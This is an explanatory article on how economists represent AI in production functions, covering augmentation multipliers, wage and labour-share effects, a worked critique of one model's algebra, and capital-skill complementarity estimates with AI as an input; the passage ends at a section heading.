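# Modelling AI as an augmentation of human labour: fixed and endogenous productivity multipliers

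## How production functions represent AI and workers

Economists often model artificial intelligence (AI) at work as a multiplier on labour. For example, a worker with AI might produce as much as 1.3 workers without it. This number, the augmentation multiplier φ, goes into a production function, which is a formula for the output a firm or a whole economy can make from its labour, capital and other inputs. Predictions about output, wages and labour's share of income depend on where φ appears in the formula and what determines it. In the simplest models, φ depends only on D, the stock of AI in use, and is called exogenous. In other models φ is endogenous, which means it also depends on something people in the model choose or acquire, such as how a firm organises its work or what its staff have learned.

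The case for an endogenous multiplier starts from firms that buy the same AI and get different results. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) illustrates this, without data, using two manufacturers that spend about the same on AI for quality control and scheduling. One sends the AI's recommendations to supervisors, who pass instructions down to the floor. The other lets operators see the AI's reasoning, override the AI and feed corrections back. The second firm ends up with higher productivity and lower staff turnover.

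*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) provides better evidence, from a field experiment on 515 high-growth startups. Every firm received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly selected group also received case studies of companies that had reorganised production around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Compared with the rest, the firms given case studies found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so the 1.9 figure is a poor guide to the typical startup's gain.

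If output is Y = F(K, L, D), with K for ordinary capital and L for labour, two firms with the same three inputs must have the same output. An economist can assign the more successful firm a higher total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured inputs do not explain, but this labels the gap without explaining it. To explain it, the function needs another variable that can differ between the firms, such as who may act on the AI's advice or how widely managers have looked for uses. Measuring D is also a problem, because although the startups had equal access to AI, the ones that found more uses probably ran more of it. Part of their lead may therefore come from a difference in D.

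### Output, marginal products and pay

Deriving wages from output takes two further assumptions. The first is competitive markets, in which each input is paid its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. A firm keeps hiring until an extra hour of work adds only as much as it costs, so the wage equals labour's marginal product. The second is constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Together, these assumptions imply that payments to the inputs add up exactly to output. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) uses both, as does much of the work on AI and wages.

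Who gains when one input grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when their relative price changes by one per cent. Two inputs are gross complements if σ is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one. A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function has the same σ at every mix of inputs.

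*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) has a handy case, an occupation that produces reports from software and analysts' hours, with equal weights on the two and σ = 1/2. With K for software and L for hours, the CES formula reduces to

Y = [½K⁻¹ + ½L⁻¹]⁻¹ = 2KL / (K + L)

With 100 hours of analysts' work and 100 units of software, output is 100 reports. One more hour of analysts' work adds half a report, so the wage is half a report an hour. Analysts earn 50 reports' worth in total, and the owners of the software earn the other 50. The table shows variations with the same 100 hours.

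| Change | σ | Output | Hourly wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Twice the software | 1/2 | 133 | 0.89 | 67% |
| Twice the software | infinite (perfect substitutes) | 150 | 0.50 | 33% |
| φ = 2 for analysts | 1/2 | 133 | 0.44 | 33% |
| φ = 2 and twice the software | 1/2 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |

Doubling the software raises analysts' wage by 78% if software and analysts are complements, because analysts become the scarce input. Output rises more if they are perfect substitutes, but the wage stays the same.

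### Where AI enters the formula

The most familiar treatment makes AI one more kind of capital:

Y = F(K, D, L)

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models production with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function of labour, traditional capital and AI capital, which covers chip clusters, data centres and proprietary model weights. The elasticity is the same for every pair of inputs, so AI capital replaces workers exactly as easily as traditional capital does.

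Treating AI as capital makes a model more likely to predict that wages rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that a one per cent improvement in capital raises the wage by s/σ per cent, where s is capital's share of income and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The wage therefore rises for any finite σ. When capital and labour are gross substitutes, better capital lowers labour's share of income but still raises the wage.

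The result holds only if all capital improves together. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, split capital into robots that produce without workers and equipment that workers use. Better robots draw investment away from the equipment. If equipment has an exponent of one third in the sector that employs people, and firms already find robots worth building, doubling the efficiency of robots cuts the wage by about 29%, although total output rises.

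A second approach counts AI as a worker:

Y = F(K, L + D/c)

Here c is the amount of AI needed to do one unit of human work, and people and AI are perfect substitutes in that work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models every type of work this way, measuring D as computing power (compute). Wages then cannot exceed the cost of the compute that could do the same work. If an hour of some job takes 5 units of compute to replicate and a unit costs $2, no employer who can buy compute will pay more than $10 for the hour. In the paper's long run, when AI can do all valuable work and compute keeps growing, wages stay positive and are on average higher than before, but labour's share of income goes to zero.

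The multiplier is the remaining option:

Y = F(K, φL)

In this equation, AI produces nothing without workers, however large D is. An analyst with φ = 2 counts as two analysts, which assumes that two analysts without AI could replace the one with AI in everything the office does. Espinal Maya's version applies φ(D) only to workers with the kind of cognitive skill that AI makes more productive.

### Augmentation, automation and the wage

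Augmentation raises what workers produce in work that they continue to do. Automation transfers a task from workers to machines or software. The difference can be hard to see from outside. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an airline choosing between two AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One watches through a camera on a hard hat and guides an untrained person through the work step by step. The other reads a trained mechanic's diagnostic data and notes, then recommends tests and procedures. With either tool, a person still does the physical work and output per head may rise, but the first tool automates the part of the job that required training.

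Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, object to using "augmenting" for any technology that works alongside people, and to the presumption that such technology raises pay. The analysts in the table show why the presumption fails. If each analyst's φ rises to 2 and the software stays the same, output per analyst rises by a third but the hourly wage falls by 11%. The wage depends on marginal product rather than average output. Each analyst now supplies two effective hours for every clock hour, but the marginal product of an effective hour has dropped from 0.50 to 0.22 because effective hours have become plentiful relative to software.

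In Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula, a one per cent rise in φ changes the wage by 1 − s/σ per cent when the amount of capital is fixed, so the wage falls only if capital's share, s, is greater than σ. Acemoglu and Restrepo put s at 0.3 to 0.4 and, on most of the evidence, σ between 0.5 and 1, and in that range the wage rises. The example starts with a higher s, of one half. The wage can still rise much less than output. With s = 1/3 and σ = 1/2, a one per cent rise in φ adds 0.67% to output and 0.33% to the wage. The wage rises further over time if investment follows. Once the software in the example has also doubled, the analysts' wage is twice what it was at the start.

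All this applies to an economy with a single product. When a trade sells its own service, prices also matter. Brookings (2026) gives the example of an electric cable stripper, which makes an electrician's skill more useful per hour but may also lower the price of the work by increasing its supply. Firms also do not necessarily want more staff when each worker produces more. The startups that received the case studies earned nearly twice the revenue of the others, but their demand for labour did not change.

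Some of the confusion comes from the word "substitute". *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates two meanings. If a firm's output is fixed, more AI lets it use fewer workers, so AI is a substitute. If the number of workers is fixed and output can grow, the same AI can raise each worker's marginal product, so AI is a complement. So a manager who reports that AI saves hours and an economist who predicts higher wages may both be right about the same production function.

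### AI as a factor of its own

Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, propose treating "digital labor", AI's capacity to do cognitive work autonomously, as a factor of production beside capital and human labour, so that its contribution to growth can be measured separately. Growth accounting multiplies each input's growth by its share of income and assigns the remaining output growth to TFP. Suppose output grows by 4% and measured capital and labour explain 3 points of it. The remaining point is TFP, and nobody can tell whether it came from AI or from better managers. If AI missing from the accounts earned 2% of income and its stock grew by 30%, a separate entry would move about 0.6 points out of TFP. When firms pay less for AI than it adds to output, however, its income share understates its contribution, and the difference is still counted in TFP.

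Farach and colleagues also argue that AI fits neither old category, since a trained model can serve any number of users at almost no extra cost, improve with use and become obsolete very quickly. The claim about cost holds for copying a model but is much weaker for running it. Restrepo assigns each unit of AI work the cost of the compute it uses, and compute is scarce at any given date. Restrepo's assumption seems better for a service that has to answer a thousand queries rather than one.

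Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, have a different reason for the separate factor. Their "artificial labour" performs tasks as workers do, but people can own it and expand it through investment, so its income can pay for further automation. With D for artificial labour and φ for the boost that AI gives to people, their production function becomes

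Y = K^α · M^(1−α), where M = [(1 − β)(φL)^ρ + βD^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight β is the share of tasks that artificial labour performs, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour at 1/(1 − ρ). A larger D lowers the wage by spreading physical capital more thinly over all labour, human and artificial, but raises it by making human work relatively scarce. On balance, the wage rises if ρ is below 1 − α and falls if ρ is above it. With α = 1/3, the dividing line is an elasticity of 3, so more artificial labour lowers pay only if it is a very close substitute for human labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* uses the same condition.

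This function also gives the same output for the two manufacturers if they have the same workers and the same values of K, D, β and φ.

### Four meanings of "endogenous"

Economists call a model of AI endogenous when it explains something that a simpler model takes as given, but what it explains varies. In some models, it is the technology itself. In *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), inventors choose between automating existing tasks and creating new ones. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labour, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to create tasks for people. Trammell and Korinek describe an opposing incentive. Once machines can substitute closely for workers, improving machines becomes worthwhile, because capital can accumulate and the labour supply in their model cannot.

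Skills can be endogenous too. A mechanic with the advisory tool can practise on realistic cases it generates, while one who follows the step-by-step guide has little reason to train. After some years, mechanics at the two airlines would have different skills, even if they had started with the same ones.

Espinal Maya also accounts for how well a firm uses what it has bought, by replacing φ(D) with φ(D, W), where W is workplace design. Using AI well takes time and money. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a US Census Bureau working paper with data for 2017 and 2021, found that manufacturers that adopted industrial AI lost productivity and profitability at first and gained later. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns that a poor start does not prove that gains will follow, since some AI projects are bad.

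An endogenous multiplier most commonly means that the firm chooses how much AI to buy. In Trammell and Korinek's model, robots are always available at a fixed cost, but firms start building them only when growth has pushed wages high enough. A multiplier can depend on a similar choice. Suppose that a worker with D units of AI produces φ(D) = 1 + 0.2√D, and that a unit of AI costs 0.05 units of output. The firm buys AI until the gain from one more unit, 0.1/√D, equals that price, which happens at D = 4, where φ is 1.4. If the price halves, the firm buys 16 units and φ rises to 1.8. The purchase is endogenous, but φ still depends only on D, so any two firms that buy 4 units per worker have a multiplier of 1.4, even if they organise their work differently.

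## A multiplier set by the stock of AI alone

Economists put multipliers on labour long before applying them to AI. In growth theory, a labour-augmenting technology is anything that makes one worker count as more than one, such as better methods of work, and it enters the production function in the same place as φ. A model in which φ depends only on the stock of AI is a special case of this, so the standard results about labour-augmenting technology apply to it, including Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the wage.

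### When a higher multiplier lowers the wage

With two inputs, capital K and labour L, the CES function is

Y = [πK^ρ + (1 − π)(φL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and π is the weight on capital. Differentiating output with respect to L gives the wage:

w = (1 − π) · φ^ρ · L^(ρ−1) · Y^(1−ρ)

Suppose φ rises by 1% while K and L stay the same. The term φ^ρ changes by ρ per cent. Output rises by 1 − s_K per cent, where s_K is capital's share of income and 1 − s_K is labour's, so the last term rises by (1 − ρ)(1 − s_K) per cent. The wage therefore changes by

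ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − s_K) = 1 − (1 − ρ)s_K = 1 − s_K/σ per cent

The 1 is the extra effective labour that each worker supplies, and s_K/σ is the fall in the price of a unit of effective labour. If s_K is 0.4 and σ is 0.5, the price falls by 0.8% and the wage rises by 0.2%. If σ is 0.3, the price falls by 1.33% and the wage falls by 0.33%. Output rises by 0.6% in both cases. Owners of capital gain 1.2% in the first case and 2% in the second.

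The formula holds only for small changes in φ, because s_K changes with φ. When capital and labour are gross complements, a higher φ makes capital scarcer relative to effective labour and raises capital's share, so each further rise in φ does less for the wage. The table starts from s_K = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, with output and the wage both initially 100 and the amounts of capital and labour fixed.

| φ | Output | Wage | Capital's share |
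|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 125 | 104 | 50% |
| 2.25 | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| 3 | 167 | 93 | 67% |

The wage peaks when capital's share reaches σ. It is back at its starting level by the time output has grown by half, and it then falls below that level. Extrapolating the initial response of 0.2% to a tripling of productivity would therefore predict a wage gain instead of a loss.

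Acemoglu and Restrepo's range for σ, 0.5 to 1, rules out an initial fall, but later evidence points to lower values. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but imprecise estimates tended to be larger, a sign that researchers and journals favour big, statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to better methods, such as comparing industries rather than countries, lowered it to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.6.

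At a capital share of 0.4, those three averages imply wage responses of +0.56%, +0.2% and −0.33%. Gechert and colleagues concede that the choice of best methods is subjective, and other modellers use higher figures. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, bases its substitution parameter on economy-wide estimates of 0.45 to 0.87. At a capital share of 0.4, the wage rises throughout that range. All these estimates cover past capital of every kind rather than office workers with AI specifically. The evidence does not settle whether the wage rises or falls in the short run.

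As in the analysts' office, the wage rises as much as φ once capital has grown in the same proportion. Pay can therefore fall only before the complementary capital catches up. That period might be short for office software but much longer for power stations or hospitals.

Acemoglu and Restrepo have a more basic objection to this kind of function. When machines take over part of a job, the work left for people changes, and a multiplier on L cannot represent that change. Their alternative divides production into tasks and gives different wage effects.

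### Hardware and software

A production function can also divide inputs by what they do. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the observation that making anything requires physical action and instructions for it. Hardware X performs the action and software S supplies the instructions:

Y = F(X, S), with X = ζN + K and S = A(hN + ψχK)

N is the number of workers, each of whom supplies ζ units of physical labour and has average skill h. K is physical capital, of which a share χ is compute, and ψ is the skill of the algorithms that run on it. A is technological knowledge, which both people and programs can use. Hardware and software are gross complements, so neither can make up for a severe shortage of the other.

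Human and digital instructions add up, on the reasoning that the same instructions should produce the same result whether they come from a person or a program. Growiec and colleagues note an important exception. If a task has two steps and a computer can do only one of them, people and software are complements in the task as a whole, even though they are perfect substitutes in the step the computer can do.

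If machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, ζ and χ are zero and the function becomes Y = F(K, AhN), which is ordinary labour-augmenting technology with Ah as the multiplier. Once compute also does some of the thinking, A multiplies human and digital work equally. Let human cognitive work hN be 100 and digital software ψχK be 50. Raising A from 1 to 1.1 raises total software from 150 to 165, and people still supply two thirds of it. Doubling the skill of the algorithms with A still at 1 raises total software to 200, and people supply only half. Better AI in this model competes with cognitive workers without making any of them more productive at their own work. With hardware fixed, the extra software lowers their marginal product.

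The long-run predictions depend on the exception for tasks with a human step. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and extinction risk, uses the same function to show both cases. If AI can do every cognitive task, output eventually grows in proportion to machines and compute. If some essential step remains human, people are the bottleneck, and growth depends on making them more productive. Growiec and colleagues expect full automation, but for their US data from 1968 to 2019, when computers could do far less, they use the version in which people and software are complements.

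### Three kinds of skill

Espinal Maya (2026), in *Augmented Human Capital*, keeps hardware and software but divides what people contribute into three parts. Physical-manual skill, H^P, covers coordination, endurance and sharp senses. Routine cognitive skill, H^C, covers following rules, processing data and recalling facts. Augmentable skill, H^A, covers judgement in context, creative synthesis, strategic reasoning and complex communication. An accountant uses routine skill to reconcile two ledgers and augmentable skill to decide whether to believe a client's explanation of the difference.

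Older classifications separated routine from non-routine tasks, on the view that computers could take over only the routine ones. Espinal Maya argues that generative AI can do much of the non-routine work too, so the non-routine category has to be split into work that AI replaces and work that it improves.

No existing survey measures augmentable skill. Espinal Maya used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to score 18,796 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations, from 0 to 100 for how far AI could raise a person's productivity. These scores averaged 48.8, and separate scores for how far AI could replace the person averaged 39.7. When a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, rescored a fifth of the tasks, its augmentation scores had a correlation of 0.76 with Haiku's but were 8.6 points higher on average. The ranking of tasks is therefore reasonably stable, but the level of the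 scores depends on the model used. The scores are also a model's assessments at one date, not measurements of output, and a more capable AI could move tasks from the augmentable group to the replaceable one.

The multiplier on augmentable skill equals 1 without AI, rises with D by smaller and smaller steps, and approaches a ceiling, φmax. Espinal Maya suggests the form

φ(D) = 1 + (φmax − 1)(1 − e^(−rD))

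where r sets how quickly φ approaches the ceiling. With φmax = 2 and r = 1, the multiplier is 1.39 at D = 0.5, 1.63 at D = 1 and 1.86 at D = 2. With totals for the whole firm, the production function is

Y = F(K, H^P + κR, H^C + φ(D)·H^A·D)

R is the stock of robots, and κ is the amount of manual skill that one robot replaces. The last term is software. From this, Espinal Maya derives the model's central claim, that AI raises the return to augmentable skill above the return to routine skill. The paper then looks for this premium in Colombian wages.

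Espinal Maya also presents the function as a generalisation of Growiec's that reduces to Acemoglu and Restrepo's task-based model when φ = 1, but the formula supports neither claim. Growiec's digital software produces instructions by itself, whereas here D only multiplies H^A, so a firm without augmentable skill gets nothing from AI. Setting φ to 1 leaves H^C + H^A·D, which contains no choice about which tasks go to machines. Routine workers lose in this model because their augmented colleagues supply more of the same cognitive input, which lowers its price, and not because AI does their work.

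### Checking the algebra

The augmentable term, φ(D)·H^A·D, contains D twice, and the main problem is the D outside the multiplier. When D = 0 the term is zero, so people with judgement and strategic sense produce nothing without AI. This contradicts the condition φ(0) = 1, which is meant to let people work at their normal productivity when there is no AI.

The wage premium depends on the same D. A unit of augmentable skill adds φ(D)·D times as much to output as a unit of routine skill. With φmax = 2 and r = 1, this factor exceeds 1 only when D is above about 0.67, although Espinal Maya states that it exceeds 1 whenever the firm has any AI. At D = 0.5 the factor is 0.70, so the augmentable worker would earn 30% less than the routine one.

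Even that threshold depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose D counts servers in thousands and a firm has two thousand, so that D = 2 and the factor is 3.7. If D counts single servers instead, D = 2,000. A smaller r can keep φ(D) the same, but the D outside φ is still a thousand times larger, and so is the premium.

Although φ has a ceiling, the effective multiplier on augmentable skill is φ(D)·D, which has no upper limit. At D = 4, φ is 1.98 and the effective multiplier is 7.9.

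The formula also breaks the rule that payments to inputs add up to output. Doubling everything the firm uses more than doubles its output, because doubling both H^A and D quadruples their product, and φ rises as well. Espinal Maya states in a later paper that F has constant returns to scale, but this is true only with respect to the three terms inside F.

An example shows the size of the problem. Let H^C, H^A and D all equal 1, and again let φmax = 2 and r = 1. Software is then 1 + 1.632 = 2.632. If hardware, which covers all the physical inputs, is also 2.632, the CES function used for the analysts' office, with equal weights and σ = 1/2, gives an output of 2.632. Doubling all the inputs multiplies output by 2.57.

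If the firm pays each input its marginal product, hardware receives 1.316, routine workers 0.5 and augmentable workers 0.816. These payments add up to the firm's entire output. Paying the AI's owner for its marginal product takes another 1.0, so the firm owes 38% more than it produces.

One defence is that AI resembles an idea, which any number of people can use at once, so a firm that doubles in size does not need to double D. Output then exactly doubles when the physical inputs and the people double. But paying those inputs their marginal products leaves nothing to pay for AI, even though firms in this model invest in D. Growiec's function handles this better because it separates A, which everybody can share, from the compute that firms have to buy.

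A modest change to the formula removes these faults. If the multiplier depends on AI per unit of augmentable skill, the term becomes

φ(D/H^A)·H^A

Without AI, the term equals H^A and people work at normal productivity. Doubling both H^A and D leaves their ratio unchanged and doubles the term, which restores constant returns. A unit of augmentable skill now adds φ(d) − d·φ′(d) times as much as a unit of routine skill, where d is D/H^A and φ′ is the slope of φ. For any concave φ that starts at 1, this multiple is greater than 1 as soon as the firm has some AI, so the premium no longer requires a threshold. Rescaling D also does no harm, since a change in r can offset it. The table compares the two versions at the same inputs.

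| | φ(D)·H^A·D | φ(D/H^A)·H^A |
|---|---|---|
| Output without AI | 1.449 | 2.273 |
| Output with D = 1 | 2.632 | 2.632 |
| Paid to hardware | 1.316 | 1.316 |
| Paid to routine skill | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Paid to augmentable skill | 0.816 | 0.632 |
| Paid to AI | 1.000 | 0.184 |
| Total paid | 3.632 | 2.632 |

The first unit of AI raises output by 82% under the original formula, mostly because it lets augmentable workers start producing, but by only 16% under the corrected one. The premium over routine skill shrinks from 63% to 26% because part of the extra output now goes to the AI's owners.

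Deleting the second D, which leaves φ(D)·H^A, lets people work without AI, but doubling every input still raises φ, and the firm in the example would owe 7% more than it makes. The same problem arises with any multiplier that depends on a firm's total AI. *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (Shin and Kang, 2026) scales human capital by 1 + φ, so people keep their ordinary productivity when φ is zero. Its φ depends on AI and on people's capacity to work with it. Whether payments add up to output in such a function depends on whether φ uses total AI or AI per person.

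The corrected version also shows that a growing premium in wage data is not enough to conclude that AI has made augmentable workers better off. Before the firm had AI, both kinds of skill earned 0.646 per unit. With D = 1 and the same hardware, routine skill earns 0.5, a fall of 23%, and augmentable skill earns 0.632, a fall of 2%. Augmentable pay falls because hardware has become the scarce input, and its owners receive a third more than before. A second unit of AI raises augmentable pay to 0.731, above its level before AI, and lowers routine pay to 0.459.

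### One number for quantity and capability

Correcting the formula leaves open what D measures. A firm with a hundred licences for a weak model and a firm with ten for a strong one might have the same D, although their staff could do very different things. The choice of measure now makes a large difference. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI compute rose from about $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or roughly 144% a year. Physical computing capacity grew faster, because chips improved, and output adjusted for quality grew faster still, because algorithms improved.

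If H^A = 1, φmax = 2, r = 1 and D was 0.1 in 2023, the corrected formula gives a φ of about 1.1 for that year. The table shows D and φ two years later if D follows each of the three measures.

| Measure of AI | Growth per year | D in 2025 | φ in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | about 144% | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| Computing capacity | about 213% | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| Quality-adjusted output | over 2,000% | over 44 | 2.0 |

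With spending as the measure, AI has raised augmentable workers' productivity by about a third in two years, and φ is still well below its ceiling. But φ has already reached its ceiling if the measure is quality-adjusted output, so more AI would not raise these workers' productivity further. Every row uses the same function, so an economist who fits φ(D) to one measure cannot apply it to another.

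Quality-adjusted output seems a natural choice because it accounts for capability, which it converts into quantity. To measure the use of AI, as opposed to its development, Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price of a given level of benchmark performance. After adjusting for the growing length of models' answers, they find that this price falls by about 94% a year, so a dollar buys roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier. This method works well for tasks that last year's models could already do. It works less well for new abilities, because a new top level of performance enters the price index only in the month after its introduction, and the index never measures what that level makes possible for the first time. For a hospital, ten AI systems that cannot read a scan are not equivalent to one that can. Korinek and McKelvey also say that the link between benchmark performance and economic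 value is uncertain.

Growiec's function at least has separate symbols for compute (χK) and algorithmic skill (ψ), but it multiplies them, so doubling either has the same effect on digital software. Growiec and colleagues put a ceiling on ψ because no algorithm can beat the best possible code for a given task. They put no ceiling on compute, so digital software in their model can grow without limit.

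A ceiling on φ is a stronger assumption, though it can make sense when AI's abilities are fixed. If AI can do half the work of preparing a legal brief in almost no time and a lawyer has to do the other half, the lawyer can produce at most twice as many briefs, so φmax = 2. But the ceiling depends on the share of the work that AI cannot do. If a better model can handle 80% of the work, the ceiling rises to 5, and at 90% it rises to 10. Holding φmax at 2 while AI improves therefore assumes that the human share of the work never shrinks.

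In the corrected formula, a more capable AI can only bring augmentable workers to the same ceiling sooner. At three units of AI per unit of augmentable skill, φ is already 1.95, and all later improvements combined could add less than 3% to what these workers contribute. A fixed ceiling is hard to defend as a default when quality-adjusted output is growing more than twentyfold a year, though it might be a fair description of a mature technology. A model with a multiplier could instead let φmax rise with capability and let D measure only the amount of AI in use.

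Returns to AI can diminish even if φ has no ceiling. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which covers everything that people or AI can do remotely. In the paper's baseline, the two sectors are complements, so a shortage of physical inputs makes the returns to AI level off. AI can improve a school's teaching materials, for example, but pupils still need a classroom and a teacher who can manage it.

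The two assumptions give very different limits. In the corrected version of the example, with 2.632 units of hardware, φmax = 2 keeps output below 2.81 however much AI the firm installs. Without a ceiling on φ, output could approach 5.26, and more hardware would raise that limit in proportion. Kording and Marinescu hold physical production fixed in their simulations, so the levelling-off looks more permanent than it would be if investment responded. They also take the elasticity between their sectors from estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing, so the point at which returns level off is quite uncertain. Investment can relieve a shortage of buildings, machines or electricity, but once φ has reached a fixed ceiling, augmentable workers can contribute more only if their number or skill increases.

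## AI capital as a complement or substitute for skilled labour

Espinal Maya's multiplier assumes that AI helps workers with good judgement. Economists can instead treat AI as a separate input and estimate how easily it replaces each kind of worker. They developed this approach for earlier machinery. In 1969 Zvi Griliches suggested that capital complements skilled workers more than unskilled ones, an idea called capital-skill complementarity. Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*, built it into a production function for the US economy.

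### Equipment and the skill premium

The function separates buildings, K_B, from equipment, K_E, and workers with a college degree, L_S, from workers without one, L_U:

Y = A · K_B^α · [μL_U^ρ + (1 − μ)X^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

X = [πK_E^η + (1 − π)L_S^η]^(1/η)

This is a nested CES function. The inner nest, X, combines equipment with skilled labour, such as design software with the engineers who use it. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour is 1/(1 − η). The outer nest combines X with unskilled labour, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ). A is general productivity.

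Dividing one group's marginal product by the other's gives the skill premium, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages:

w_S/w_U = [(1 − μ)(1 − π)/μ] · X^(ρ−η) · L_S^(η−1) · L_U^(1−ρ)

Buildings and general productivity don't affect the premium because they raise both wages by the same proportion. Equipment appears only inside X, so more of it raises the premium if it replaces unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones (ρ > η). *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality* (Violante, 2022) gives ρ = 0.55 and η = −0.45 for US data from 1963 to 2019, which correspond to elasticities of 2.2 and 0.69.

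An example with those two exponents and no buildings shows the size of the effect. It starts with one unit each of equipment, skilled labour and unskilled labour. With μ = 1/3 and π = 1/4, skilled workers earn 1.5 times as much as unskilled workers. If equipment then becomes 55% cheaper, firms double the amount they use.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 1 | 2 |
| Output | 100 | 111 |
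| Unskilled wage | 100 | 105 |
| Skilled wage | 150 | 183 |
| Skill premium | 1.50 | 1.75 |

The premium rises because skilled workers have become scarcer relative to the equipment they work with, not because anyone has become more skilled or the production function has changed. If the number of skilled workers also grew by just over a quarter, the premium would return to 1.5.

Equipment prices and the number of graduates are observable, so economists can test this account. Krusell and colleagues found that changes in observed inputs explained most of the variation in the US skill premium over thirty years. Maliar, Maliar and Tsener, in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality Twenty Years After*, found that the framework still worked well for 1992 to 2017, when the premium rose steadily rather than following its earlier U shape. Ohanian, Orak and Shen, in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity,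 Inequality, and Labor Share*, reached a similar conclusion. The main rival explanation is an unmeasured trend in technology that favours skilled workers. When Violante adds such a trend to the equation for the premium, its coefficient is 0.020 with a standard error of 0.036, so it could easily be zero.

The model explains the level of unskilled pay less well. It predicts that cheaper equipment raises the unskilled wage, as in the table, but that wage stagnated in the United States. Violante's possible remedies include adding to the model slow productivity growth in consumer goods or changes in institutions such as the minimum wage, and nesting the inputs differently. If equipment is nested with unskilled workers and replaces them directly, more equipment can lower their wage.

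Capital-skill complementarity has also not held in every period. According to Violante, there is no trace of it in nineteenth-century manufacturing, when capital replaced skilled labour. It emerged in the 1920s and 1930s, as factories moved from assembly lines to continuous and batch processes. Recent evidence is mixed. Studies of broadband, health care and immigration support it, but a study of tax breaks for manufacturing investment found that equipment complemented production workers. Earlier equipment is therefore a weak guide to whether AI will complement or replace skilled labour.

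### Adding AI to the function

In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate the same kind of function with AI as an additional input. National accounts have no separate entry for AI capital, so Luduvice and Pinheiro first construct a price and a quantity for it.

Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate the price with a hedonic regression, which separates changes in price from changes in quality. They use the release prices of 56 AI chips from 2013 onwards and control for computing performance, memory and power consumption. The price of a chip of constant quality fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year.

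The estimated quantity of AI capital starts at zero in 2012. It grows each year by that year's investment divided by the price index, and depreciates by 15.6% a year. In 2019 dollars, the stock grows from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, which is still less than 5% of the value of buildings and other structures. The investment figures are a weak point because they record money flowing into AI companies, including mergers and acquisitions, which may only transfer existing assets to a new owner.

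The data series for this stock is too short for the estimation, so Luduvice and Pinheiro use the official stock of computers and peripherals, which includes AI chips and the servers that hold them but also much ordinary hardware. The chip price has the smaller role of an instrument, a variable that should be unrelated to the model's errors.

AI enters in a third nest between the other two:

Z = [(1 − m)X^θ + mD^θ]^(1/θ)

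Y = A · K_B^α · [L_U^ρ + Z^ρ]^(β/ρ)

X is again skilled labour combined with equipment, m is the weight on AI, and α and β sum to slightly less than one, which leaves about 4% of output as profit. A more general version of the model lets AI and equipment work with unskilled labour too, but Luduvice and Pinheiro leave this out when they estimate the model, so their results cannot show whether AI directly replaces unskilled workers or helps them.

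They estimate seven parameters by the generalised method of moments, choosing the values that bring the model closest, on average over the years, to satisfying a list of conditions. These include the ratio of skilled to unskilled wage bills, labour's share of income, and equal returns on different kinds of capital. Combining the conditions with the instruments gives 22 equations.

| Inputs | Exponent | Standard error | Elasticity |
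|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour and equipment | −3.174 | 0.098 | 0.24 |
| AI and the skilled-labour and equipment composite | −0.118 | 0.010 | 0.89 |
| Unskilled labour and everything in Z | 0.630 | 0.005 | 2.7 |

The AI weight is 2.4%. Luduvice and Pinheiro conclude that AI complements skilled workers and their equipment, and they find little evidence in the data that it is broadly replacing skilled labour.

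### How far 0.89 can be told from 1

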